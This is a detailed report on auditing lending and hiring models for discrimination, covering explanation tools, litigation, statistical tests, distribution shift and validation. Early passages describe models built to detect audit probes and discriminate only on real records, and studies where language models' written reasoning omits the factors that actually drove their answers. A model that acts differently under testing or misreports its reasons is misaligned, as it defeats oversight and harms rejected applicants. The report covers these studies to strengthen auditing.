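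Two methods can agree because they make the same mistake, so a more direct test is whether the inputs a tool names drive the model's decisions. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the research organization FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, tested commercial and open-source tools this way on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably found inputs that mattered to rejections, even in complex models. No tool was best at everything, and results depended on how people set up and used the tools. These findings support using such tools, but a lender still has to test the one it chooses on its own model.

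Those tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the tool. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how someone could. SHAP estimates Shapley values, while LIME fits a simple model to the scores of slightly altered copies of an applicant. Both send the model artificial records, many of them unrealistic. The researchers built models that detected such records and scored them without using race or sex, but discriminated by race or sex on real records. The explanations then mostly pointed to harmless inputs.

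A bank is unlikely to build a model that behaves differently when tested, but it may buy a model from a vendor whose code it can't see. The bank can reduce the risk by comparing pairs of real applicants who are alike except for one input, since a model can't identify real records as a test. An independent reviewer with access to the code could look for this behavior directly.

Language models that read a whole loan file can write fluent reasons that have little to do with the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, models likewise didn't mention race and sex when these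 had affected their decisions.

Newer models may report the reasons for their decisions more accurately, but a lender can't assume so. A tool can test each reason a language model writes by deleting the corresponding fact from the file, or replacing it with an ordinary value, and running the application again several times. If the decision and score stay the same, the reason was probably not a principal one.

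Simplified explanations can also be true but incomplete, as in Barach's test on census data. A tool that explains a simplified copy of a model should report how much of the real score difference the listed reasons account for.

### What a lawyer has to decide about the wording

Software can find a banned phrase, but it can't determine whether the remaining reasons are specific enough. The commentary's example, "length of residence", shows that a reason can be short and still comply. But suppose one input to the bank's model is a "cash-flow score" that another algorithm calculates from bank transactions. Putting "cash-flow score" on the notice would be accurate, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. The bank could instead cite frequent overdrafts, if those lowered the score, but a lawyer has to decide whether the law requires that. Testing the wording on ordinary readers would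 help, though it wouldn't settle the legal question.

Software also can't determine which reason is the principal one when several valid methods disagree. In the two-input example, the Shapley values put debts ahead of missed payments, 40 points to 30. But restoring either input to its reference value would have been enough for approval, with a score of 650 for debts and 640 for missed payments. Both are principal reasons in any ordinary sense, and the notice should list both. When each of ten inputs lowers the score by a few points, it may be harder to decide which reasons to list, and the regulation doesn't define how similar two lists must be to count as "substantially similar".

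The bank should therefore choose one method and one reference before launch, write down why, and use them for every applicant. Otherwise, an employee could pick whichever list of reasons looks least awkward for each applicant. Months at the current address, a possible proxy for race, is among the top four reasons with both references, so the bank can expect rejected applicants to ask about it.

### Rejected job applicants

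Employers have no general duty under federal law to explain why they rejected an applicant. If an applicant sues for disparate treatment, the employer will usually have to give a nondiscriminatory reason, and a jury may treat a false one as evidence of discrimination. An employer that uses an automated résumé screener therefore has some reason to save an accurate explanation of each decision, even if it never sends that explanation to the applicant.

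The main exception is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers hiring decisions that use a "consumer report", such as a background check. Before getting the report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a chance to correct mistakes. A lawsuit against Eightfold, which sells hiring software, concerns whether these rules also cover an AI-generated score.

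Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes a "Match Score" that runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps and ranks candidates for each job. Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through links containing Eightfold's name and got no interview. The complaint alleges that Eightfold combines applications with data from other sources, including social media profiles, location and internet activity, and that neither woman could see or correct the result.

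The claim doesn't require proof of bias. The plaintiffs must show that the score is a consumer report and that Eightfold is a "consumer reporting agency", which the Act defines as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply reports to others. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the court must also consider whether an exemption applies for information that comes only from a company's own dealings with the consumer.

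Eightfold argues that it sells software that employers use internally on information from candidates (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, April 2026). In its final brief, the company denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). It has also said it does "not scrape social media and the like" (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*).

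Much of the case will probably depend on where the data came from. The allegation about location and internet activity is weak so far because, for their own applications, the plaintiffs make it only "upon information and belief", the phrase used for facts that a plaintiff can't yet prove. The claim about professional websites has better support. The complaint cites Eightfold's privacy policy, which it says confirms that the platform takes in data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. The complaint also relies on a 2024 circular in which the CFPB suggested that a company could fall under the Act by collecting data to train an algorithm that scores workers. The bureau withdrew that circular on the same day as the two on lending. The court can still adopt the circular's reasoning, but the plaintiffs can no longer cite it as the agency's current view.

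The plaintiffs sued in California state court on January 20, 2026, and Eightfold moved the case to federal court (No. 3:26-cv-1768), according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on August 4 but had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the case in September.

If the plaintiffs win, job applicants would get a copy of the report and a way to dispute errors in it, but not the kind of notice that a lender must send. The Act's rule on key factors applies to credit scores, so an applicant with a Match Score of 1.5 might learn what data Eightfold held but not which data lowered the score. An employer can prepare for either result by having its checking tool list every data source behind a vendor's score and flag any that didn't come from the applicant or the employer.

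### State notice laws for hiring

Colorado came closest to a general duty to explain with its 2024 AI law, which would have required employers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The state repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and has narrower notice and disclosure duties. The state published draft rules in August, so employers hiring there should check what the final version requires after a rejection.

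The other state rules that Epstein Becker Green describes mainly require telling people that a tool is in use. Illinois already requires this notice, but its civil rights agency withdrew draft rules on what the notice must contain. From October 1, 2027, Connecticut will require employers whose tools interact directly with applicants to disclose the tool's name and purpose, the categories of personal data it analyzes and how it assesses them. Applicants will learn in general terms how the tool works, but not why it rejected any one of them. From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations add disclosures and, with exceptions, a right to opt out.

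## How well a passed check holds on other data

Suppose the bank launches model C from its search, which had an impact ratio of 0.81 on the test data. Six months later, the ratio among new applicants is 0.74. The original calculation may still have been correct, because a pass can fail to hold for four reasons:

- The test sample was small, and chance made the gap look smaller than it was.
- The people applying now differ from those in the test data.
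- The bank has changed the cut-off or the way it uses the scores.
- The bank picked this model because it did well on those particular data.

More data from the same applicants would reduce the effects of chance, but they wouldn't show how the model performs in another state or at another cut-off.

### How far chance can move a ratio

A confidence interval shows how far chance could plausibly have moved the impact ratio. A common formula for the two ends of a 95% interval is:

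ratio × e^(±1.96 × E), where E = √[(1 − s₁) ÷ (n₁ × s₁) + (1 − s₂) ÷ (n₂ × s₂)]

As in the z-test, s is a group's selection rate and n is its number of applicants. These two invented lenders have the same ratio:

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lender | 600 of 1,000 | 51 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.70 to 1.04 |
| Large lender | 60,000 of 100,000 | 5,100 of 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

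Both lenders pass the four-fifths rule, but the small lender's data fit a serious disparity as well as they fit no disparity. Nearly all the uncertainty in its ratio comes from the sample of 100 Black applicants, so adding white applicants would barely help. With the same proportions and approval rates, it would need about 1,100 Black applicants to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.80. If its model's true ratio were 0.78, a sample of its current size would still pass about 40% of the time, compared with about 1% for a sample the size of the large lender's.

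Experiments on public data show the same effect. In *Access Denied* (2025), cutting the audit sample by 70% reduced the share of estimates inside the full audit's 95% interval from 100% to 68%. When the real disparity was small, an audit could find bias against the wrong group. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew repeated samples of 1,000 records and found that fairness measures varied widely, notably on HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit.

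### The pymetrics study

The best evidence on whether a passed check holds in real hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. In the study's data, applicants who scored above 0.5 counted as recommended. For the average position, 58% of applicants did. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

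Pymetrics set out to remove bias from every model. In a study funded by the company, outside researchers inspected seven of the models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. An earlier analysis by pymetrics staff pooled all positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but not when they tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if it failed both the four-fifths rule and the z-test.

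| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

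Among Black applicants who reported their race, 30.7% applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. When the study treated Black women as a separate group, 43.8% of their applications went to positions with an adverse impact against them.

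The 82 positions on the list drew far more than their share of Black applicants' applications. This is partly because the test is more likely to detect a gap, and so list a position, when the position has many Black applicants.

The counts in the table include the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which lowered the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. The correction is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged results, or roughly four of the 82. It also discards some real disparities, especially at positions with few applicants, so the true number could be above 82.

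Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. The study left these applicants out and tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the affected applications and positions. The totals are probably too low, but the 10.6% could be too high or too low if the untested positions differ from the tested ones. New York City's audits have the same weakness because they are not allowed to use inferred race or sex, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Anyone who doesn't report these details is left out of the calculation.

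The study doesn't establish that any employer broke the law. It doesn't measure how good the applicants were or how well the games predict job performance, and it can't show whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. It also doesn't record whom the employers hired. The study applied an American standard to applicants around the world. Only about 35% of those who gave a country were in the United States, so Title VII may not cover many of these decisions. Game-based screening may also differ from résumé screening.

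The study also does not explain why the vendor's precautions fell short. One plausible reason is that pymetrics trained each model on current employees and profiles from its database, and later applicants may have been quite different.

Rejections also tended to fall on the same applicants. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An employer therefore can't assume that applicants its screener wrongly rejects will get a fair chance elsewhere, particularly if other employers use the same vendor.

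### Passes that hide a failure

Pooling hid a similar problem at Barcelona's public employment agency. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. But the impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs. These disparities arose from several parts of the process together, including the keywords analysts chose and the employers' selections, so testing the software alone would not have found them.

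Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's official example of an audit seems to merge data from several employers. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported passing impact ratios, above 0.80. Employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether the law covers them, so those with bad results may not publish. The high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the tools are fair.

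### Moving a model to another place

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used a Census Bureau survey of about 1.7 million working people to predict who earned more than $50,000. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in the other 49, its accuracy and the gap between racial groups both varied substantially. A model adjusted to select groups equally in the state where it was trained could fail to do so in others.

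The adjustment also reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Adjusting one model for the whole country cut the gap between white and Black people from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3, but a national gap near zero can hide gaps in opposite directions in individual states.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) ran a smaller test with four types of model, all trained to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They trained mortgage models on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and applied them to data from a more rural area nearby. They did the same with income models, from California to Tennessee. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

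| Model | Mortgages, Suffolk County | Mortgages, rural area | Income, California | Income, Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

Every gap grew on the new data, and in both tests the model that had the smallest gap on the original data no longer did. Two tests are too few to show how often this happens, and Ding and colleagues found changes in both directions. But a lender that chose the random forest based on its Suffolk County results would have chosen the wrong model for the rural area.

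A gap in approval rates can widen even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. If 90% of group A and 80% of group B would repay, the approval rates are 83% and 76%, a ratio of 0.92. In a region where a large employer has closed, only 60% of group B might repay. The group's approval rate then falls to 62% and the ratio to 0.75. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that when only the groups' repayment rates change, some fairness measures stay exactly the same and others change. Anyone reporting that a model is "still fair" therefore needs to say which measure they used.

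The limit for an acceptable gap may not transfer to other populations either. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) describes two cities audited against a limit taken from another population. A fair system fails the audit in one city and an unfair system passes in the other, because the gap a fair system would produce differs between places. The paper therefore recommends recalculating the limit for each population. A recalculated limit would be useful in an investigation, but a company can't substitute it for a fixed legal formula such as New York City's.

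### Moving a model to another year

A passed check seems to hold better over time than across places, at least over a few years. Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on data from each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in selection rates stayed almost constant. A model adjusted to remove the gap in 2014 still had almost none in 2018.

This is reassuring for a bank that retests once a year, but the years from 2014 to 2018 included no recession, and a national survey doesn't capture changes in who applies to a particular lender. A new advertising campaign or a partnership with a car dealer could change the bank's mix of applicants within weeks.

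### Using the same scores differently

The bank's comparison of cut-offs showed that one model can pass at 580 and fail at 620. The same problem arises when a hiring vendor's clients sort applicants into more categories than the audit used. Some pymetrics clients split the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others divided all applicants into five tiers. A pass at the 0.5 cut-off does not show who reached the top tier.

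The computer that runs a model can shift its effective cut-off. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models, records and thresholds the same but changed how the hardware and software did the arithmetic. Small changes in precision altered some decisions near the cut-off but none of the planned, unweighted audit results. More aggressive settings, which companies use to save memory and time, sometimes altered those audit results too.

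In a test of predicting employment, the open language model Mistral Small 3.2 selected 45% of people at full precision and 54% when compressed to a format called FP8. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the compressed version passed the study's 5-point limit, which the original had failed. When the compressed version selected the same number of people as the original, it also failed the limit.

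No four-fifths result changed in any of the tests. In a smaller language model and two conventional types of model, the aggressive settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail results whose confidence interval included the limit, and none of the other 43. A reviewer can therefore treat a pass far from the limit as fairly safe from this problem. Changes in prompt or layout are a further risk for a language model, because an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests" (Vohra and Ravikiran).

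### Choosing the model that happened to pass

A bank that tests many models and keeps the one with the smallest gap may partly be selecting for luck. Suppose it trains 100 models that all have a true impact ratio of 0.76, and chance typically moves each measured ratio by 0.03. If those errors were independent, the highest of the 100 measured ratios would average about 0.835. The bank would seem to have found a model that passes, although none has a true ratio high enough to pass. In practice the effect is smaller, because models tested on the same applicants share some of the same chance error.

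Black, Gillis and Hall call this "d-hacking", after "p-hacking", in which researchers repeat an analysis until a result looks significant. It can be deliberate, but a bank can also do it by accident while looking for a fairer model.

In one experiment, researchers split Boston mortgage data into training and test sets in ten different ways and compared four types of model. Logistic regression had the largest average gap between men and women, 20.1 percentage points, while the others averaged between 9.0 and 10.6. But on the split where its gap was smallest, logistic regression had a gap of only 6.7 points, while the others had gaps of 8.4 to 12.8. A developer who ran only that split would have picked the model with the largest average gap as the fairest. On the German credit data, the gap for logistic regression averaged 9.2 points but fell to 0.8 on its best split, again the smallest of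 the four.

Audits choose less reliably among methods for reducing bias when data on race or sex are missing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that with logistic regression, the chosen method changed in 37.3% of cases overall, but in only 20.1% of cases where most people's group was available. With random forests, it changed in 41.1% of cases.

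Searching for a fairer model can still be worthwhile despite these results, since the reductions in disparity that Laufer and colleagues found on the Adult data held up on new records. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) trained models on small subsets and measured them on the full population, which removes chance variation from the choice of test sample. For many datasets and types of model, disparities still varied much more than accuracy, so some of the retrained models really were fairer than others.

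The bank should therefore set aside a final group of applicants before it begins the search and use them only once, to test the chosen model. Before that test, it should compare the candidates on several random splits of the remaining data and report the average. It should also record how many models it tried, since a ratio of 0.81 means less if it comes from the best of 3,000 models than if it comes from the only one. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that a company that claims its model is fair should have to show that the result isn't a product of chance or of a convenient way of measuring it, as courts have long expected plaintiffs to do when they claim a disparity.

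### Why the popular datasets are weak evidence

Much of the research on these methods uses three old public datasets. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls Adult, COMPAS and South German Credit the de facto benchmarks and acknowledges that all three have problems. A vendor that says its tool "works on standard benchmarks" is usually referring to at least one of them.

The Adult dataset records whether people in a 1994 survey earned more than $50,000, not whether they applied for a job or did it well. Ding and colleagues found it in more than 300 papers on fairness, and it is a standard example in both Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They showed that the $50,000 threshold distorts results. About 76% of all the people in the survey earned less than that, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women, so a model can be right about most members of either group by predicting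 a low income for nearly everyone. A standard model was 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, compared with 85% overall. In other applications, models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

With an income cutoff near $25,000, close to the median income at the time, removing the gap in selection rates reduced accuracy significantly more than with a cutoff near $50,000. A bank that relied on tests with the Adult dataset might therefore underestimate how much accuracy it would lose by adopting a less discriminatory alternative.

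The Adult dataset also has much larger gaps than most reviewers will have to judge. In Barach's version, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have high incomes, so even a perfectly accurate model would have an impact ratio of 0.36. A tool that detects a gap of that size may still be unreliable when the ratio is between 0.75 and 0.85.

The German data contain only 1,000 loans, from the 1970s. If a test set has 70 people in one group and 130 in the other, with approval rates near 75%, chance alone typically moves the gap in approval rates by about 6 percentage points. An improvement from 9 points to 1 could be mostly luck.

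The COMPAS dataset covers criminal defendants and whether they were arrested again within two years. It includes prior offenses and the severity of the charge, but nothing about debts, income or work. Researchers can use it to check that a method runs on more than one kind of data, but not to estimate how often the method would be right about a lender.

Public mortgage records come closer because they describe real applications, but Zhang and Chu note that a model trained on them learns to reproduce past lending decisions. If lenders discriminated, the model could score well by copying their decisions. A lender's own past applications, with real outcomes, are better evidence than any of these public datasets.

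### False alarms and missed violations

A buyer of a checking tool would want to know how often it flags a lawful model and how often it clears an unlawful one. No published study appears to have measured either rate for a complete compliance checker across several datasets.

Barach's tool, tested on Adult and COMPAS, is the closest example, but its high AUC measures how well it finds decisions that depend on protected characteristics, not legal violations. It flags a decision only if the decision actually changes, so by its own definition it has no false alarms. It misses any proxy that nobody has told it to look for. Neither the AUC nor the absence of false alarms can serve as an error rate for legal compliance.

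Such a measurement would need a large collection of models that courts had already judged. Very few cases reach a judgment, and those that do depend on evidence about business necessity that isn't in the data.

A company can partly measure the tool's accuracy by planting faults. It could build 40 versions of the personal-loan model, hide a known proxy for race in 20 of them, and run the tool on all 40 without identifying the faulty ones. If the tool flags 15 of the 20 faulty versions and 3 of the others, it misses 25% of the planted faults and raises false alarms on 15% of the clean models. Vohra and Ravikiran similarly recommend a "planted control" for audits of language models. The results would apply only to the kinds of fault planted, but a vendor that can't provide even these figures has little basis for claiming that its tool is accurate.

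### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lenders and employers see outcomes only for the people they accept, so error rates are unreliable, and so is any claim that a model is equally accurate for every group. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that the impact ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't require outcomes.

In this invented example, each group has 1,000 applicants. The bank approves 700 from group A, of whom 630 repay, and 500 from group B, of whom 450 repay. In both groups, 90% of approved borrowers repay. The bank also wants to know what share of each group's good borrowers it approved, which depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

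| Assumed repayment rate among rejected applicants | Good borrowers approved, group A | Good borrowers approved, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 50% |

If rejected applicants in both groups would have repaid at the same rate, the bank turns away more of the good borrowers in group B. If 90% of those in group A and 30% of those in group B would have repaid, the bank turns away more of the good borrowers in group A. The bank's own records can't rule out either possibility, and a tool that calculates error rates only for approved borrowers would not reveal the problem.

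The missing outcomes also affect retraining. If the bank wrongly rejects most applicants with short stays at their current address, it collects few records that could correct the mistake. In hiring, the pymetrics models were trained to identify good candidates using data on people the employer had already hired, so they had no examples of people who would have done well but never got the job.

The most direct remedy is for the bank to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see who repays. This costs money, and the results apply only to people near the cut-off. The bank can also use credit reports to see how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, though this leaves out anyone who couldn't borrow elsewhere, and the other loans may have had different terms. If it does neither, its tool should print a range of error rates based on several assumptions, as in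 the table, instead of a single rate.

### When to test again

New York City requires a yearly audit of hiring tools. For other models, the evidence supports retesting on fixed dates and also after the model or its applicants change. The quarterly check below is a matter of judgment, because no study has established the best interval.

| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Before launch | The chosen model on applicants set aside from the search, at every likely cut-off |
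| Once the smallest main group has about 1,000 new applicants | Impact ratios and their intervals for real decisions, by state and product or by job |
| Every quarter | Approval rates, the mix of applicants and the share whose race is missing |
| Before a new state, product or job | The model on local or similar applicants, with a full retest once real data arrive |
| Before a change of model, prompt, cut-off or computing setup | The old and new versions on the same applicants |
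| Every year | All the checks, including proxies and less discriminatory alternatives |

A small employer may never have 1,000 applicants from one group. It can combine several years of data for the same job if the screener hasn't changed. It should also report the confidence interval so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for a pass.

When an audit compares an old model with a new one, its conclusion can depend on the formula used for the confidence interval. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated 2,000 audits of whether updates had changed the gap in error rates between two groups. Switching formulas, with the same data and interval width, raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 reported a smaller gap when the gap had not shrunk. The remaining audits were inconclusive.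 A bank should therefore choose its formula, and the smallest change it will treat as important, before it sees the results.

Ceross and Zhu also show why the measured gap is rarely zero, even when the true gap is. If a model selects half of each group overall, the measured gap in a sample of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other will average about 2 percentage points. Chance differences in either direction count as a gap, so they don't cancel out. The tool should also print each group's selection rate, because a gap can shrink when the better-treated group does worse and the other does no better.

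Between scheduled tests, these signs should prompt an earlier one:

- The impact ratio is above 0.80, but its interval extends below 0.80.
- The ratio for the first real applicants is well below the one from the test data, which suggests that the search selected a lucky model.
- The overall approval rate moves by several points although nobody has changed the lending policy.
- One state, branch or job has a much lower ratio than the pooled figure.
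- More applicants leave out their race, or the share that the tool can't match to census data rises.

Frequent testing produces more false alarms, just as testing many groups does. A bank that runs twelve tests a year can lower the significance threshold for each test to about 0.4%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. Alternatively, it can repeat a failed test on new applicants before it changes the model. If it waits for new applicants, it should set a deadline in advance, because a real disparity would affect more people during the delay.

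## What lawyers, model validators and auditors must still decide

Six months after launch, the bank's model C has an impact ratio of 0.74 among real applicants. The tool can confirm the figure and calculate how much chance might have affected it. It can't determine whether the model is lawful or whether the bank should replace it, because those decisions depend on five remaining questions that need other evidence.

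| Question | Who usually answers it in the firm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which practice is at issue? | Lawyer, with the staff who run the system | Settings, decision logs, rules that run before or after the model |
| Did it cause the disparity? | Statistician | Results at each stage, applicants' qualifications |
| Is it justified? | Model validator for a loan model, industrial psychologist for a hiring model | Repayment records or a validity study |
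| Is an alternative good enough? | Business executive, with advice from compliance staff | Results of the search, cost in dollars |
| Was there intent? | Lawyer | Emails, meeting notes, testimony, matched-application tests |

A model validator reviews a bank's model independently of the people who built it. If someone sues, a judge or jury can overrule the lawyers, validators and auditors.

### The practice, its effect and the intent behind it

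Suppose the bank automatically rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and the model scores everyone else. The rule lets through 95% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants. The model then approves 60% of the remaining white applicants and 53% of the remaining Black applicants. Overall approval rates are 57% and 42%, for the ratio of 0.74. The bankruptcy rule has a ratio of 0.84 and the model 0.88, so retraining the model would leave more than half of the gap.

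In a hiring case with the same numbers, each stage would pass the four-fifths rule, so the employer would argue that the applicant must challenge the stages separately. The employer's lawyer can make that argument only if the employer kept the results for each stage.

The cause may also lie outside the firm. If a new advertising campaign brought in more Black applicants with short credit histories, the ratio would fall even though the model hadn't changed. A statistician can check this by comparing applicants with similar histories. But if the comparison also held months at the current address constant, it would hide any disparity that this input creates.

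A bank can know about a gap without intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished between choosing a policy because of its effect on a group and choosing it in spite of that effect. If a bank knows about the gap but keeps months at the current address in its model because that input predicts repayment, the bank is acting in spite of the effect.

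### What a validity study involves

A lender can check its model against what it wants to predict, because borrowers either repay or default. Job performance is harder to define and measure, so an employer that has to justify a screener usually hires an industrial psychologist to carry out a validity study. The Uniform Guidelines recognize three kinds:

- A criterion-related study shows that scores go up and down with a measure of job performance.
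- A content study shows that the test is a sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist.
- A construct study shows that the test measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, and that the trait matters for the job.

A résumé screener doesn't give applicants a sample of the work, so its employer will usually need a criterion-related study. The main steps are:

1. Analyze the job to find out which tasks matter and what they require.
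2. Choose a measure of performance on those tasks, such as sales, errors or supervisors' ratings, and check it for bias.
3. Score current employees, or score applicants without using the result and measure the performance of those who get the job.
4. Calculate the correlation between scores and performance, and test whether chance could explain it.
5. Show that the evidence supports the way the employer uses the scores, including its cut-off.
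6. Where there are enough people, check whether scores predict performance equally well for each group.

For a correlation r among n employees, the usual test in step 4 is:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

A t-statistic above about 2 is significant at the 5% level. If the screener's scores have a correlation of 0.25 with supervisors' ratings, t is 3.6 with 200 employees but only 1.8 with 50. A small employer may therefore be unable to validate a screener that a large one could. Even for the large employer, the scores account for only about 6% of the variation in ratings (r²). The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they call for closer review when an employer relies on a weak correlation from a large sample to justify a test with a large adverse impact.

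Employees have already passed some kind of selection, so their scores vary less than applicants' scores do, which usually lowers the correlation. Psychologists often correct for this:

corrected r = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If u is 1.5, the correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36. The correction assumes that the same straight-line relationship holds for people the employer never hired, which the employer's data can't confirm.

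A vendor's accuracy figure can't replace this work, because the model may be accurately predicting the wrong outcome. A screener trained to predict which applicants recruiters advanced in the past could have an AUC of 0.90 without predicting job performance. The pymetrics models learned to distinguish current employees from other people, so accuracy at that task doesn't show that the people they recommended would perform better.

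A performance measure can also be biased. Suppose men and women at a call center resolve the same number of calls, but supervisors give men an average rating of 3.8 and women 3.4. A screening model trained on the ratings may give women lower scores and still look accurate, because the vendor tests it against the same ratings. The psychologist needs to notice that the ratings don't match the number of calls resolved.

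Validation results for one job don't automatically carry over to another. A study of call center staff does little to justify using the same screener for warehouse workers unless a job analysis shows that the two jobs involve much the same work. Under the Guidelines, a test's reputation and a vendor's promotional material don't count as evidence of validity.

Under the Justice Department's June opinion, most employers could skip such a study. An employer that skips it is relying on judges to agree that a plausible link to the job is enough.

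### What 35 interviews found about lenders

The fullest public account of how lenders make these decisions comes from Black and colleagues. They approached more than 100 people who had tested financial models for discrimination or worked to reduce it, and interviewed 35, from dozens of organizations, for up to an hour each.

Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. These teams typically sort models by risk first. Models that set prices or decide who gets a loan receive the most testing, while those further from the customer receive less.

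Beyond that, the lenders had no common metric or threshold. Many calculated impact ratios or standardized differences, but one bank compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. If the model didn't widen the historical difference between groups, the bank considered it low risk. This checks accuracy, so a model could pass even if an equally accurate one had a smaller gap in approval rates between groups. Another bank often skipped statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because its staff weren't sure what they would change in response to the results.

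One engineer said they had probably never seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in exactly the same way. Several interviewees blamed regulators for not setting a numerical target. The lack of rules let some lenders try better methods, including adversarial training, which one engineer found far more effective than dropping one input at a time. But most still relied on dropping inputs, and a former regulator said companies generally went no further.

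Many lenders would accept almost no loss of accuracy. A vendor described modelers who rejected alternatives with a KS of 0.49 because the current model had 0.50. Another vendor had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. The former regulator knew of several companies that allowed no loss at all.

Yet lenders often let a model become less accurate as conditions change before they retrain it. One vendor asked why a company that accepts a decline of 2.5% or 5% before retraining couldn't accept the same decline to reduce a disparity. For the bank with the personal-loan model, a tolerance of 2.5% would be enough to choose model E. The bank could reply that it accepts gradual decline only because retraining costs money, whereas model E would be less accurate from the first day. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify treating a tiny loss of accuracy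 as important when the aim is to reduce a disparity while ignoring a much larger loss between retrainings.

A vendor described the question of how much performance to give up as "the source of half of my misery in life". Executives on the business side made the final decision. They could reject an alternative as too expensive and accept the legal risk, even if the fair lending team advised against it.

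Many lenders also kept data on race away from the people who built the models, and some wouldn't show them the test results. A developer might learn that a model had to change but not why. One engineer left a job partly because of this separation.

Lenders did this work mainly because of supervision. Bank examiners can inspect a lender's practices without waiting for a complaint, and one lawyer worried more about their visits than about lawsuits. The lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Before launching a model with a disparity, lenders often prepared a memo for examiners that listed its inputs, performance, test results and any rejected alternatives. Some interviewees thought their firms put more effort into justifying existing models than into looking for better ones.

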